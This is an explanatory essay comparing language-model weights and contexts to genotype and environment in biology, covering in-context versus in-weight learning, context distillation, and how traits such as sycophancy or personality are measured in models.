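For commercial models, then, the answer depends on which kind of copying is meant. A company that installs a finished model on thousands of servers copies the weights. If it trains the next model from scratch, it reuses code, data and methods, but not the old weights. If it fine-tunes a model, it copies the weights, changes them by further training and passes on the changed version. Hintze suggests the name "Lamarckian self-modification" for a lineage of models that fine-tuned themselves, after the idea that organisms pass on traits they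 acquire during life. Hintze did not test such a lineage.

A model can also inherit traits through its parent's outputs. Hintze also used the language model Qwen3-0.6B as a parent and trained a child with random starting weights to match the parent's token probabilities on text the parent had written. After 2 billion tokens, the child had recovered about a third of its parent's margin over chance on standard tests. The child's resemblance to its parent came partly from what the parent wrote, and neither the copied code nor the child's starting weights could explain that part.

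### The genome as a generative model

Mitchell and Cheney (2024) make the reverse comparison in *The Genomic Code*, using neural networks to explain the genome. They reject the popular image of the genome as a blueprint because its parts don't correspond to parts of the body. They prefer to compare it to a variational autoencoder, a network with a narrow middle. For example, the network's encoder can compress pictures of horses into a few numbers called latent variables, and its decoder can expand such numbers into a new picture of a horse. In their comparison, evolution is the encoder, DNA holds the latent variables, and development is the decoder. They point out that an embryo, unlike an autoencoder, has to build its own decoder as it grows.

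Comparing the genome to a decoder's latent variables doesn't fit neatly with the usual view that a network's weights correspond to the genotype. A trained decoder keeps the same weights while the latent variables differ from picture to picture, and in a language model the context changes from use to use. Taken strictly, the comparison would make DNA correspond to the prompt, and the cellular machinery that reads it to the weights. But Mitchell and Cheney also describe the genome as a network whose weights evolution has set, which again makes the weights correspond to the genotype.

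Their proposal identifies a real similarity between genomes and trained networks. In both, many elements jointly affect each trait, and their effects don't simply add up. This similarity only weakly supports the wider analogy, however, because they took the model from machine learning.

### Exact copies and fresh starts

Weights are a far more convenient genotype than any biologists have. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 paper, observes that nobody can measure human reaction norms for complex traits, because one human genotype cannot be tested in different environments. With plants and animals, biologists can use clones or inbred lines, as Woltereck did, but each copy is a new individual with its own accidents of development. A tester can copy a file of weights exactly and run it in a million contexts without any run affecting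 another. The tester can also save a conversation halfway through and continue it in several ways.

Another difficulty Lewontin describes is that genotypes may not be spread evenly over environments. An animal sensitive to heat may seek cooler places, and people may treat someone differently because of a genetic trait such as skin colour. Controlled testing removes this difficulty for AI models, because a tester can give every model the same contexts. The difficulty returns in ordinary use, because people choose models partly for how they behave. A model with a reputation for good code will receive more programming questions, so usage records from two models reflect different contexts as well as different weights.

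A new conversation also returns the model to its starting state, whereas biologists often describe development as permanent. *Reflections on the Role of Differentiation Processes in Forming Behavioral Phenotypes* distinguishes irreversible plasticity, in which conditions during development have a lasting effect, from reversible plasticity, in which an individual adjusts repeatedly throughout its life. According to *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, in most models of how plasticity evolves in changing populations, the environment sets the phenotype only once.

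It is less clear that most developmental plasticity is permanent. Burggren (2020), in *Phenotypic Switching Resulting From Developmental Plasticity*, argues that the literature is skewed because researchers have mostly looked for permanent changes. Fruit flies that gain cold tolerance as larvae can lose it as adults, while heat tolerance gained the same way only partly reverses. *The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments* describes similarly mixed cases. A freshwater snail that thickens its shell against predators can fully reverse the change only if the predators disappear early in its life. The water flea *Daphnia barbata* can dismantle its defences after exposure to tadpole shrimps but not to a predatory water bug.

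Behaviour is often easier to reverse than anatomy. *Plasticity in climate change responses* gives penguin huddling as an example of reversible plasticity. The effects of context on a language model are closest to this kind, while the effects of training are closer to lasting developmental change. The weights therefore suit the role of genotype on the shorter timescale, because they stay constant through many conversations, and the training code suits it on the longer one, because it stays constant through many training runs. However, no animal resets as a model does. The weights are unchanged after a conversation, but a penguin that leaves the huddle is older and has used up some of its fat.

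### Contexts that carry information

Temperature and food vary by amount, so a biologist who has measured a trait at 16 °C and 25 °C can make a reasonable guess about 21 °C. A language model's contexts have no such natural order. Adding "not" to an instruction may reverse the model's behaviour, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave it unchanged. Contexts can also contain statements of fact and instructions. Some biological environments carry information too. For example, water fleas (*Daphnia*) respond to a chemical from midge larvae as a sign of danger. But a water flea responds to only a few such signs, whereas a language model responds to almost anything people can write.

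Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, found that the form of information matters even when its content is the same. They gave language models evidence about a coin with an unknown chance of heads, either as a list of tosses or as the total numbers of heads and tails. The two forms are equivalent for an ideal reasoner who begins with all possible chances equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, that reasoner expects heads on the next toss with probability

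(k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses gives an estimate of 0.5, and so do 20 heads in 40. But one more head raises the estimate to 0.6 in the first case and only to about 0.51 in the second. The estimate alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on, or therefore how far new evidence should move it.

Li and colleagues picked cases in which a model gave nearly the same estimate, within 0.02, whether it saw 64 tosses as a list or as totals, and then added the same 16 new tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran on their own machines, the estimate based on totals moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the list. In a fifth, Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the list moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on totals. In the sixth, Qwen3-32B, the two estimates moved equally, but the model still responded very differently to the list and the totals when the question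 asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses.

They also calculated how many new tosses the old evidence was worth to each model. Across nine models, 64 old tosses counted for between 20 and 53 new ones when given as a list, and between 9 and 151 when given as totals. The largest models, with up to 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

In each comparison the weights were identical and the current answers nearly so. A norm built from single answers would treat the two contexts as the same and miss the difference in how the answers change with new evidence. How quickly Woltereck's overfed water fleas recovered also depended on their history. The full context-to-behaviour mapping covers such cases, because the old evidence followed by the new is a longer context, but a tester has to measure those longer contexts too. These experiments concern coins, so they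 can't show how large the effect is for other things, such as a model's opinion of a user's argument.

### Outputs that become context

In a long run a model supplies part of its own context. If y_t is its output at step t and e_t is whatever a user or tool returns, the next context is

c_{t+1} = (c_t, y_t, e_t)

Biologists call it niche construction when organisms alter their surroundings and then live with the results, as beavers do when they dam a stream. Lewontin's heat-sensitive animal does something similar by moving to a cooler place.

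In the coin experiments, Qwen3-8B's predictions of the next toss barely followed a probability given in its instructions. The model scored 0.10 on a scale where 1 means following the probability fully, but 0.93 after it had written out 16 imagined tosses. When three larger models reasoned in writing before answering, they wrote down the totals from 64 old tosses, added the new tosses and used the sum. The old tosses then counted as much as 58 to 67 tosses, whichever form they came in.

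The models used their own written totals even when these were wrong. Suppose a model reads a list with 32 heads in 64 tosses but writes down 36, and then sees 4 heads in 16 more tosses. By the formula above, it will estimate 0.50 instead of 0.45, because the wrong total is now part of the environment for everything it writes afterwards.

In a long run, the genotype affects the environment, so two models that begin with the same prompt may soon face different contexts. A tester can count only the starting context as the environment and treat everything the model then writes as behaviour. The reaction norm then gives the expected result of the whole run, including any trouble the model makes for itself. Alternatively, the tester can give both models the same fixed transcript and compare their next steps. This compares single responses more cleanly, but it hides differences in the situations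 each model would have created.

### Memory and learning in use

All this assumes that the weights stay constant in use and that a new conversation starts clean. The first assumption still matches normal practice. Downes (2026) says in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a commentary on a November 2026 paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, that developers normally train a model and then freeze it. Fan and colleagues present an exception, a model that can adjust its own weights. They tested it by giving it a broken version to repair, and the results improved with size. Hintze lists other systems that write their own training examples and update their weights on them. All of these are research projects rather than products.

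The second assumption is less safe, because chat assistants such as ChatGPT can already save notes about a user and insert them into later conversations. These notes are part of the context and do not change the weights, but with them a new conversation does not reset the context as fully as it seems to.

The results of Li and colleagues suggest that when a memory system replaces old conversations with a summary, the summary can preserve the model's current answer but still change how the model responds to later evidence. The change went in opposite directions in different models, so no single correction would work for all of them.

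Suppose a deployed system did update its weights after each exchange, by a procedure U:

W_{t+1} = U(W_t, c_t, y_t)

The starting weights W₀, the learning procedure U and the decoding rule would together still fix the probability of each behaviour after any given history. A reaction norm would therefore exist over whole histories instead of single contexts, and a tester could measure it by restoring a saved copy of W₀ before each history. The genotype would then include the learning code as well as the weights.

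*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* considers constant learning a very plausible design for artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-like abilities). People learn constantly too. What they learn in the first minutes of thinking about a problem shapes the next few minutes, and without this they would be like amnesiacs. Current language models get some of the same benefit by writing intermediate results into their context, which can sometimes substitute for changing their weights.

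## What training leaves to the context and what it moves into the weights

A network can often get the same answer from its context or from its weights. If a prompt mentions that Paris is the capital of France and then asks for the capital, the network may copy the name or recall it, and the reply alone doesn't show which. Evolutionary biologists study a similar distinction between developing a trait in response to a cue and developing it whether or not the cue is present.

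Their prediction, as Ku and colleagues summarise it, is that selection favours plasticity when the environment varies and reliable cues are available. It favours a fixed trait when the environment is stable, when cues are poor or when plasticity is too costly. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose predators are present in a share p of seasons and a cue correctly indicates their presence or absence with probability r. Both kinds of mistake do equal harm, and responding to the cue has a cost k on the same scale. A plastic animal then does better than the best fixed one if

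r − k > max(p, 1 − p)

If predators appear in half of all seasons, it is well worth following a cue that is right 80 per cent of the time and takes no resources to use. But if they appear in 90 per cent of seasons, an animal would be right more often by always growing its defences than by following the cue.

Turney's *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* lists the disadvantages that learning can have as a form of plasticity. Learning uses energy, and an animal may never have the experiences it needs to learn from. The animal is also vulnerable until it has learned, whereas one that avoids snakes by instinct doesn't need to survive an encounter with a snake first.

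### Waddington's flies

In 1953 the biologist Conrad Waddington reported that selection had turned a plastic response into a fixed trait, a process he called genetic assimilation. He exposed fruit fly pupae to a heat shock, after which about 40 per cent of the flies developed wings without a crossvein, a short vein that joins two long ones. He bred only from those flies and repeated the heat shock in every generation. After about 20 generations, as Ng and Kinjo (2022) recount in *Computational Modelling of Plasticity-Led Evolution*, the crossvein was missing with or without the heat shock.

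Selection can make a trait that once required heat appear without it, even if the heat changes no genes. Suppose the effects of many genes add up to a score for each fly, and the crossvein fails to form if the score is above 10 at normal temperatures or above 6 after a heat shock. A fly with a score of 7 lacks the crossvein only if heated. Breeding from the flies above 6 raises the scores of later generations, until some flies exceed 10 and lack the crossvein without heat. If a missing crossvein counts as 1 and a present one as 0, the typical reaction norm has changed from 0 without heat and 1 with heat to 1 in both conditions.

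Waddington thought this explanation too simple, though he did not reject it. He believed selection had built a new canalised path of development that small disturbances no longer affected. Theodosius Dobzhansky and Ernst Mayr saw only ordinary selection among variants already present. When Fanti and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2017 and sequenced the DNA, they traced the wing patterns to small deletions and to mobile pieces of DNA that the heat had activated, so some of the variation was probably new.

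### Stability and cues in small transformers

Ku and colleagues compare Waddington's flies to a network that at first relies on its prompt and later gives the same answers without it. They tested the evolutionary prediction on four-layer transformers, varying task stability and prompt reliability separately.

In their first task, the network sees ten points from a sine wave, f_t(x) = A_t sin(x + φ_t), and predicts the height of the wave at another position. Random noise added to the ten heights, with a variance σ² between 0 and 1.5, makes the prompt less reliable. The amplitude and phase, together θ_t, change from one training step t to the next by the rule

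θ_t = α θ_{t−1} + (1 − α) θ̃_t

where θ̃_t is a fresh random draw. At α = 0 every step has a new wave, and at α = 1 the wave never changes.

Under this rule, when α is below 1, the variance of the amplitudes and phases settles at (1 − α)/(1 + α) times that of fresh draws, which is one ninth at α = 0.8. Higher stability therefore makes the waves less varied as well as slower to change, so a network can do fairly well by learning one average wave.

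The second task avoids this problem. It uses Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, and gives each of 1,623 characters a hidden label, 0 or 1. The prompt contains two labelled images, one of which shows the same character as the image the network must label. The network can copy that label or use the one it has learned for the character. Each label in the prompt is correct with probability ρ, from 0.5 to 1, and each hidden label stays the same from one step to the next with probability γ. Stability is α = 2γ − 1, and about half of the labels are 1 at every level of stability.

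Each task had 11 levels of stability and 12 of cue reliability. Nine further configurations varied the number of characters. Three random starts for each configuration brought the total to 819 runs of 50,000 steps each.

To find out which source a network relied on, Ku and colleagues gave it prompts that conflicted with its training. They drew a new task at random, took the prompt's examples from it, and compared the network's answer with two targets. E_ICL is the error relative to the answer the prompt implies, and E_IWL the error relative to the answer for the current training task. The score is

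S_ICL = E_IWL / (E_ICL + E_IWL)

Suppose the training wave has height 1 at the query position, the wave in the prompt has height −0.5, and the network predicts −0.2. The squared errors are E_ICL = (−0.2 + 0.5)² = 0.09 and E_IWL = (−0.2 − 1)² = 1.44, so the score is 1.44 / 1.53, or about 0.94. This means the network relies mainly on its context, whereas a score near 0 would mean that it ignored the prompt. The score compares two errors and doesn't measure accuracy, so a prediction of 10 would score 0.42 though it is far from both targets.

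Training produces both the in-context and the in-weight strategy, and both are stored in the weights. They differ in the shape of their reaction norms. The answer varies with the examples in the prompt under in-context learning but not under in-weight learning.

By the end of training, the results mostly agreed with the prediction. In the sine task, reliance on context fell steeply as stability rose, and it almost vanished as α approached 1. Volatile tasks with reliable prompts produced strong reliance on context. In Omniglot, cue reliability mattered most at stabilities below about 0.95, and reliance on context then dropped sharply as the labels became permanent. (One heading in the paper reads "Stable environments favor ICL", but the text under it and the plotted scores show the opposite.)

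The exception was the networks trained on Omniglot with perfectly reliable prompts, which kept relying on context even when the labels never changed. Evolutionary theory predicts instead that selection will remove plasticity an organism no longer needs. Ku and colleagues suggest that a transformer may need almost no resources to maintain its use of context, or that memorising the labels may be too difficult to learn. The first suggestion is plausible because a transformer performs the same number of operations on a prompt whether or not the prompt affects its answer, so ignoring the prompt saves no energy. Most of the other drawbacks on Turney's list have no counterpart here either.

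### Which strategy comes first

The two tasks also differed in whether networks relied first on the context or on their weights. With permanent labels, Omniglot networks used the context first and gradually shifted to their weights, as in genetic assimilation. In the sine task at α = 0.8, networks relied on their weights first and began using the prompt later, especially when the prompt was reliable.

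Ku and colleagues attribute the order to the cost of learning each strategy. Memorising labels for 1,623 characters takes many examples, whereas copying the label of a matching image is easy for attention to learn. For sine waves, one typical wave is easy to store, but fitting a new wave to ten points requires the network to learn a regression procedure. They measured this cost as the total loss a network accumulates during training,

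L = −Σ_t log P(y_t | x_t, W_{t−1})

where W_{t−1} is the weights before step t. For the sine task they added up squared errors instead. A strategy that the network learns early has a low total. They measured in-context learning where the task changed constantly and the prompts were perfect, and in-weight learning where the task was constant and the prompts were uninformative. In both tasks the cheaper strategy was the one that had appeared first.

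Two tasks are too few to establish the connection, so the researchers also varied the difficulty of learning directly. With stability at 0.999 and prompts 95 per cent reliable, they reduced the number of characters in steps from 1,623 to 100. With all 1,623 characters, the networks relied on context throughout. With 100, they relied on their weights at first, scoring below 0.2, and later switched to context.

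This is less surprising given how often the network sees each character. Seeing all 1,623 characters at least once takes about 12,900 random draws on average, while seeing all 100 takes only about 520. Even at a stability of 0.999, each label flips about once every 2,000 steps. With 128 prompts per step and queries spread evenly, a network sees each character about 160 times between flips when there are 1,623 characters, and 2,560 times when there are 100. Because the experiment changed only the number of characters, it is the best evidence in the paper that how hard each strategy is to learn determines which comes first.

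Ku and colleagues compare evolution and training by function, since both adapt a system to what is predictable in its surroundings, but do not claim that the mechanisms match. Waddington selected among many flies with different genes, while gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights to reduce the loss. The experiments support using evolutionary theory to predict when a network will rely on its prompt, at least in small networks on simple tasks, but they don't support applying claims about genes or development to networks.

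### Context use that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) had already described the loss of in-context learning in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They gave 12-layer networks eight labelled Omniglot images and asked them to label a ninth. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the ninth, and each character's label stayed fixed throughout training, so the networks could either use the label in the context or recall it from their weights. To test context use, the researchers relabelled two characters 0 and 1 at random in each prompt. Accuracy on this test rose and then declined over runs of up to 50 million steps, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier experiment in the same setting had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, so it did not show the decline.

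Those run lengths suggest that context use may have persisted in Ku and colleagues' experiments with perfect prompts because training stopped too early for it to fade. They trained for 50,000 steps, a thousandth of the longest runs in the 2023 study, where context use faded even though the prompts were also perfectly reliable. The two tasks differ in their labels and number of examples, so only longer runs of the newer task could test this explanation. Until then, it is risky to treat the result as a permanent exception to the biological prediction.

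It is not obvious why training should abandon copying from the context if copying already solves the task. Singh and colleagues proposed that attention never matches two different images of a character perfectly, which leaves a small error that memorised labels avoid. That error would be a cost of plasticity, the k in the inequality above. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* by putting an exact copy of the query image in the prompt. Context use then persisted in a two-layer network and showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer one. Both results fit the proposed explanation well.

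Their two-layer networks also show that "moving into the weights" can be an overstatement. After context use had faded, the networks still performed barely above chance when the correct label was missing from the prompt. When the label was present, they chose it even if the prompt paired it with the wrong character. They had memorised which label belonged to which character but could only choose among the labels in the prompt. Their reaction norm had become flat with respect to how the prompt paired images and labels, but not with respect to which labels it contained. A test that varied only the pairings would therefore wrongly suggest that the context no longer mattered.

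The two strategies also shared parts. As one gave way to the other, the second layer hardly changed, while attention heads in the first layer switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. Networks trained on data that could be solved only from context learned slowly, but they learned fast when given the second layer of a network that had ended up relying on memorised labels. This result bears on a question Ku and colleagues leave open, whether early context use helps a network acquire in-weight solutions. In the corresponding biological process, the Baldwin effect, learning keeps animals alive long enough for selection to produce an inherited solution. Singh and colleagues demonstrated help in the opposite direction, with circuits from the later strategy helping networks learn the earlier one.

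Once memorisation is complete, a network may not learn to use context. In the 2025 experiments, networks that had fully learned to memorise did not acquire in-context learning when moved to data that normally produces it. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) explains this mathematically for a simplified transformer. Gradient descent changes weights in response to errors, and a memorised association removes the errors that would otherwise strengthen the in-context circuit.

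### Why rare cases stay with the context

Language models store an enormous number of facts and still learn from their prompts, so training evidently doesn't move everything into the weights. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, explain this with a model that has two predictors, one using memory and one using context, and a gate that learns which is better for each input. If an input has occurred N times in training and has C possible labels, the memory predictor's loss exceeds the best possible loss by about

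((C − 1) / 2) × ln N / N

With ten labels, memory's excess loss is about 1.04 after an input has occurred 10 times and 0.03 after 1,000. The context predictor does not improve like this, because irrelevant examples in the prompt keep causing errors. If those errors keep its excess loss at 0.2, memory predicts better after roughly 105 occurrences. Common inputs reach that point early, while rare ones reach it late or never. Noise in the inputs also delays it, and Chan and colleagues found that with enough noise, context use did not fade at all.

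The 2023 experiments fit this account. Adding more characters slowed the decline of context use, as did a moderately skewed distribution, in which a few characters are common and most are rare. Under an extreme skew, in-context learning never appeared. Text has many rare words and a skewed distribution, and Singh and colleagues suggest this may be why nobody had reported the decline in large language models, though they had not tested such models. They also found that penalising large weights during training preserved context use for as long as they ran the experiment, so the outcome depends on the training method as well as the data.

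Architecture also affects how much a network relies on context. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) reproduced the decline on Omniglot and compared ordinary 12-layer networks with two alternatives. One starts with four layers and grows by duplicating them, and the other applies the same four layers three times. Both alternatives continued to use context more than the ordinary network did, and memorised less. Evolutionary predictions about environments should therefore specify which learner they apply to.

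Chan and colleagues also produced a small version of the effect in a real language model, Gemini Nano 1. They fine-tuned it on eight questions and answers about where people live, including one that said Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. They then asked again with a prompt that said she lived in Kjheergg, an invented city. The original model always gave the city in the prompt, but the fine-tuned one sometimes gave the memorised city. Even when it didn't, the memorised answer had become more probable. This shows that memorised facts can override a prompt, but it is weak evidence about ordinary training because the model was deliberately drilled on a few answers.

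A network that memorises its training tasks can still use its context. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on several families of tasks, including predicting the colour of the next ball from an urn. They compared the networks with two ideal reasoners: a memorising one, which assumes that the urn is one of those seen in training, and a generalising one, which allows for any urn.

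Suppose training included only two urns, with 20 and 70 per cent red balls. After 20 reds in 40 draws, the generalising reasoner expects red with probability 21/42, or 0.5. The memorising reasoner concludes that the urn is almost certainly the second and answers 0.70. It uses every draw in the context, but only to choose between urns it already knows. With an intermediate number of training tasks, the networks first resembled the generalising reasoner and later the memorising one. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this order as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, since a list of all the tasks predicts the training data better but takes longer to learn. Their theory predicts that doubling the number of tasks more than doubles the time before the change, and their experimental results matched this prediction.

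### Writing a prompt into the weights

Developers can also move the effect of a context into the weights on purpose. In context distillation, they train a model to behave without a prompt p as it did with one. If W is the original weights and W′ the new ones, the aim is to make

Σ_c q(c) · KL[ P_W(· | p, c) ‖ P_W′(· | c) ]

as small as possible, where q(c) is the share of each context c in the training data and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A perfect result would make the norm of the new model without the prompt equal to the norm of the old model with it, but only over the contexts that q covers. The objective places no constraint on other contexts.

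An exact equivalence exists for a single step of the computation. In a transformer layer, attention first collects information from the context into a vector, and a feed-forward network then multiplies that vector by a weight matrix F. Let a be the vector without some part of the context and a + δ the vector with it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning without training* that the layer gives the same output without that part of the context if F changes by

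ΔF = (F δ) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

For example, let F be the identity matrix, a = (2, 0) and δ = (0, 1). Then ΔF has rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 0), and (F + ΔF)a = (2, 1), which equals a + δ. In a ten-layer transformer, the outputs of the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the proof to the design used in Google's Gemma models.

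A prompt doesn't rewrite the network while it runs. Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the hardware never computes it. The identity also holds for meaningless prompts and untrained networks, so it can't by itself explain how a model learns from examples. The update also depends on the token the layer is processing, so in general no single change to the weights reproduces a context's effect exactly for every token. In the example above, the same ΔF would have no effect on a different token with a = (0, 2), although the context may well matter for that token too.

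Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) looked for the best single change anyway. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, they ran Gemma 3 1B with and without an instruction, recorded the differences in each layer, and solved for one fixed adjustment that fitted them as closely as possible. This has the same purpose as context distillation, though it matches the model's internal vectors instead of its outputs. Accuracy compared as follows:

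| Task | With the instruction | Adjusted weights, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Add numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up entries in an invented list of 32 | 100% | 91% |

For arithmetic, ten examples were enough to replace the instruction completely. Capitals were a clear failure by comparison, even though the model already knew most of them. Accuracy on the invented lists fell considerably when the question was worded differently from the one used to compute the adjustment. The new weights therefore reproduced the prompted behaviour in familiar contexts, but not the whole reaction norm.

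Turney points out that Lamarckian inheritance of acquired traits requires working backwards from a body and its environment to the genes that would produce that body, which he considers implausible for organisms and usually intractable for computers. Gradient descent and least squares find approximate solutions to the analogous problem for networks. Context distillation resembles genetic assimilation in its result, since a response that once needed a cue now appears without it, but its mechanism is closer to Lamarckian inheritance.

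### Phenocopies and the division of causes

A change in the environment can have an effect that resembles a mutation's. The geneticist Richard Goldschmidt named such cases phenocopies in 1935. For example, one mutation makes fruit flies yellow instead of brownish grey, and larvae with normal genes also become yellow flies if they eat silver salts. Ng and Kinjo describe computer models of gene networks in which mutations and small environmental disturbances produce a similar range of phenotypes.

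A prompt can produce a phenocopy of a fine-tuned model. Suppose a model answers in French 2 per cent of the time by default and 95 per cent of the time when the prompt tells it to. A distilled version answers in French 95 per cent of the time without the instruction. Given a French reply from each, nobody could tell which reply came from which version. The same behaviour can come from the weights or the context, which may seem to undermine any attempt to divide causes between them.

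A single French reply can't be divided into a share due to the weights and a share due to the prompt, since the instruction has its effect only because training taught the model to follow instructions. Ku and colleagues make the same point about in-context learning in general, which a network acquires through changes to its weights. A yellow fly's colour likewise can't be divided into a share from silver and a share from its genes.

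Differences between cases, however, can be attributed to the context or the weights. Deleting the instruction takes the original model from 95 per cent to 2 with the weights unchanged, so the instruction explains that difference. Without any instruction, the distilled model differs from the original by 93 percentage points, and only the weights can explain that. Both explanations hold even though the two models give identical replies. The implicit updates don't contradict them either, because they only redescribe what one set of weights does with a context, without changing those weights.

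A breeder can expose a phenocopy by raising the fly's offspring on ordinary food, where they turn out brownish grey. The equivalent test for a language model is to remove the instruction and run the same weights again. Someone with access to the weights can do this in seconds, but a customer who can't see the system prompt has no way to do it and may mistake a standing instruction for a property of the model.

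## What it means for a model to have a trait

People who call a model cautious, honest or sycophantic usually mean that it tends to behave that way in general. Removing an instruction and running the same weights again can't establish this, because it only shows whether the instruction caused a behaviour. Biologists call any measurable characteristic a trait, but psychologists reserve the word for a lasting tendency that people have to different degrees, such as being anxious or outgoing. Anyone who says a model has a trait in the psychological sense has to explain how the trait can last while the model's behaviour changes between contexts.

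### Average, slope and residual

Researchers who study animal behaviour have the same problem, because an animal that is bolder than its neighbours may still hide when a hawk passes. In 2010 Niels Dingemanse and colleagues proposed describing each animal by a behavioural reaction norm, a line that relates its behaviour to some feature of its surroundings. Most behaviour is reversible, so a biologist can test one animal under several conditions and draw a line for it alone. For individual i in observation j,

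y_ij = (b₀ + u_i) + (b₁ + v_i)·x_j + e_ij

where y is the behaviour and x the condition. The average individual has intercept b₀ and slope b₁, and u_i and v_i are individual i's departures from them. The intercept b₀ + u_i stands for the individual's average tendency, the slope b₁ + v_i for its plasticity, and the residual e_ij for whatever the line fails to predict.

For a language model, the weights take the place of the individual. Let x be how hard a user insists on a false statement, from 0 to 4, and y the percentage of replies that agree with it. Two invented models might behave like this:

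| Insistence (x) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 70% | 50% |

Model A follows the line 10 + 15x and Model B the line 30 + 5x. Going by the intercepts, B is the more sycophantic of the two. But a tester could just as well call the strongest level 0 and count down from there, and then the intercepts are 70 for A and 50 for B. With the zero in the middle, they are equal. The slopes are 15 and 5 in every case. Moving the zero to x = c changes individual i's intercept to

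(b₀ + u_i) + (b₁ + v_i)·c

which is simply the line's prediction for condition c. The intercept is an average tendency only if the zero sits at the average condition, and that depends on the context distribution. Where insistence averages 1, Model A agrees 25 per cent of the time and Model B 35 per cent. Where it averages 3, the figures are 55 and 45.

The residual measures unpredictability, although to compare individuals on it a researcher must also let the typical size of e_ij differ between them. In a language model it has two sources. Sampling makes replies to the same context differ, and contexts with the same x differ in other ways, such as the subject of the false statement. A tester can separate the two by running one context many times. (Since a percentage can't fall below 0 or exceed 100, a straight line is only a rough description here, and fitting it to the logit of the rate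 works better.)

### Persons, situations and states

In the person-situation debate, psychologists argued for decades about whether people have traits at all. Walter Mischel pointed out in 1968 that personality scores seldom correlate above about 0.30 with what people do in a particular situation, which leaves 91 per cent of the variation unexplained. Some concluded that situations govern behaviour and that traits are largely an illusion. According to *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026), the finding that most variation in trait-related behaviour occurs within each person, from one moment to the next, helped to settle the debate. Later theories describe a trait as a distribution of momentary states around a stable level, so we can learn much more about a person from an average over many occasions than from a single one.

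Latent state-trait theory expresses this as a sum. In the notation of Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, the profile of person u measured in context c is

ψ_uc = τ_u + σ_uc + ε_uc

where τ is the trait, σ the state that the context brings out, and ε measurement error. The trait corresponds to the intercept of a behavioural reaction norm with its zero at the average condition. The state includes the effect of the slope, but the theory doesn't require anyone to specify which feature of the context produced it.

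The equation is hard to apply. Harry and colleagues took three posts each from 1,667 Reddit users, had GPT-4o infer a psychological profile from features of each post, and attributed 72 to 74 per cent of the variation to differences within a person. That figure includes measurement error, and with only three posts per person, chance alone makes some people's averages higher than others'. If the scores were pure noise with variance 1, averages of three would have variance 1/3, and a calculation that didn't correct for this would give a between-person share of (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 25 per cent, even if nobody had any traits. The reported share was 26 to 28 per cent. Harry and Feng applied a correction to the same data and got about 1 per cent for the Big Five traits. The two methods used to extract features from the posts also barely agreed about any single dimension, with an average correlation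 of 0.06. The profiles are probably too noisy to show how much of human personality is stable.

### What a questionnaire measures in a model

Many researchers have given language models personality questionnaires written for people. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, checked whether the scores reflect traits. They gave a 300-item inventory, which 20,993 people had also answered, to 56 post-trained models (46 with public weights and 10 proprietary). The inventory covers the "Big Five" personality dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and become upset). The models answered each item in a fresh context at temperature 0.

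Agreeing with "I worry about things" raises a respondent's neuroticism score, which makes the item forward-keyed. "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, because agreeing with it lowers the score. An anxious respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second. A respondent who simply favours high numbers agrees with both, and psychologists call such a habit a response bias. If θ_i is respondent i's trait, B_i the bias and m the midpoint of the scale, the answer to item j is

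A_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + B_i + ε_ij

with k_j = +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise and leaves a forward mean F and a reverse mean R for each respondent:

F_i = θ_i + B_i
R_i = 2m − θ_i + B_i

The trait enters the two means with opposite signs and the bias enters with the same sign. Across respondents, the constant 2m has no effect on the covariance and the two terms that mix trait and bias cancel, so

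Cov(F, R) = Var(B) − Var(θ)

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reverse means and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it is positive. If trait and bias are also unrelated to each other, F and R have the same variance, Var(θ) + Var(B), and the correlation ρ gives the share of bias directly:

Var(B) / (Var(θ) + Var(B)) = (1 + ρ) / 2

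Meyer and colleagues found opposite signs in people and models on all five dimensions:

| Dimension | Correlation in people | Correlation in models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 |

By the formula, bias accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models and 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people. Five of the models gave the same number to every item, but leaving them out changed none of the signs. Some models favoured the high end of the scale and others the low end, so the bias was not simply a tendency to agree with everything.

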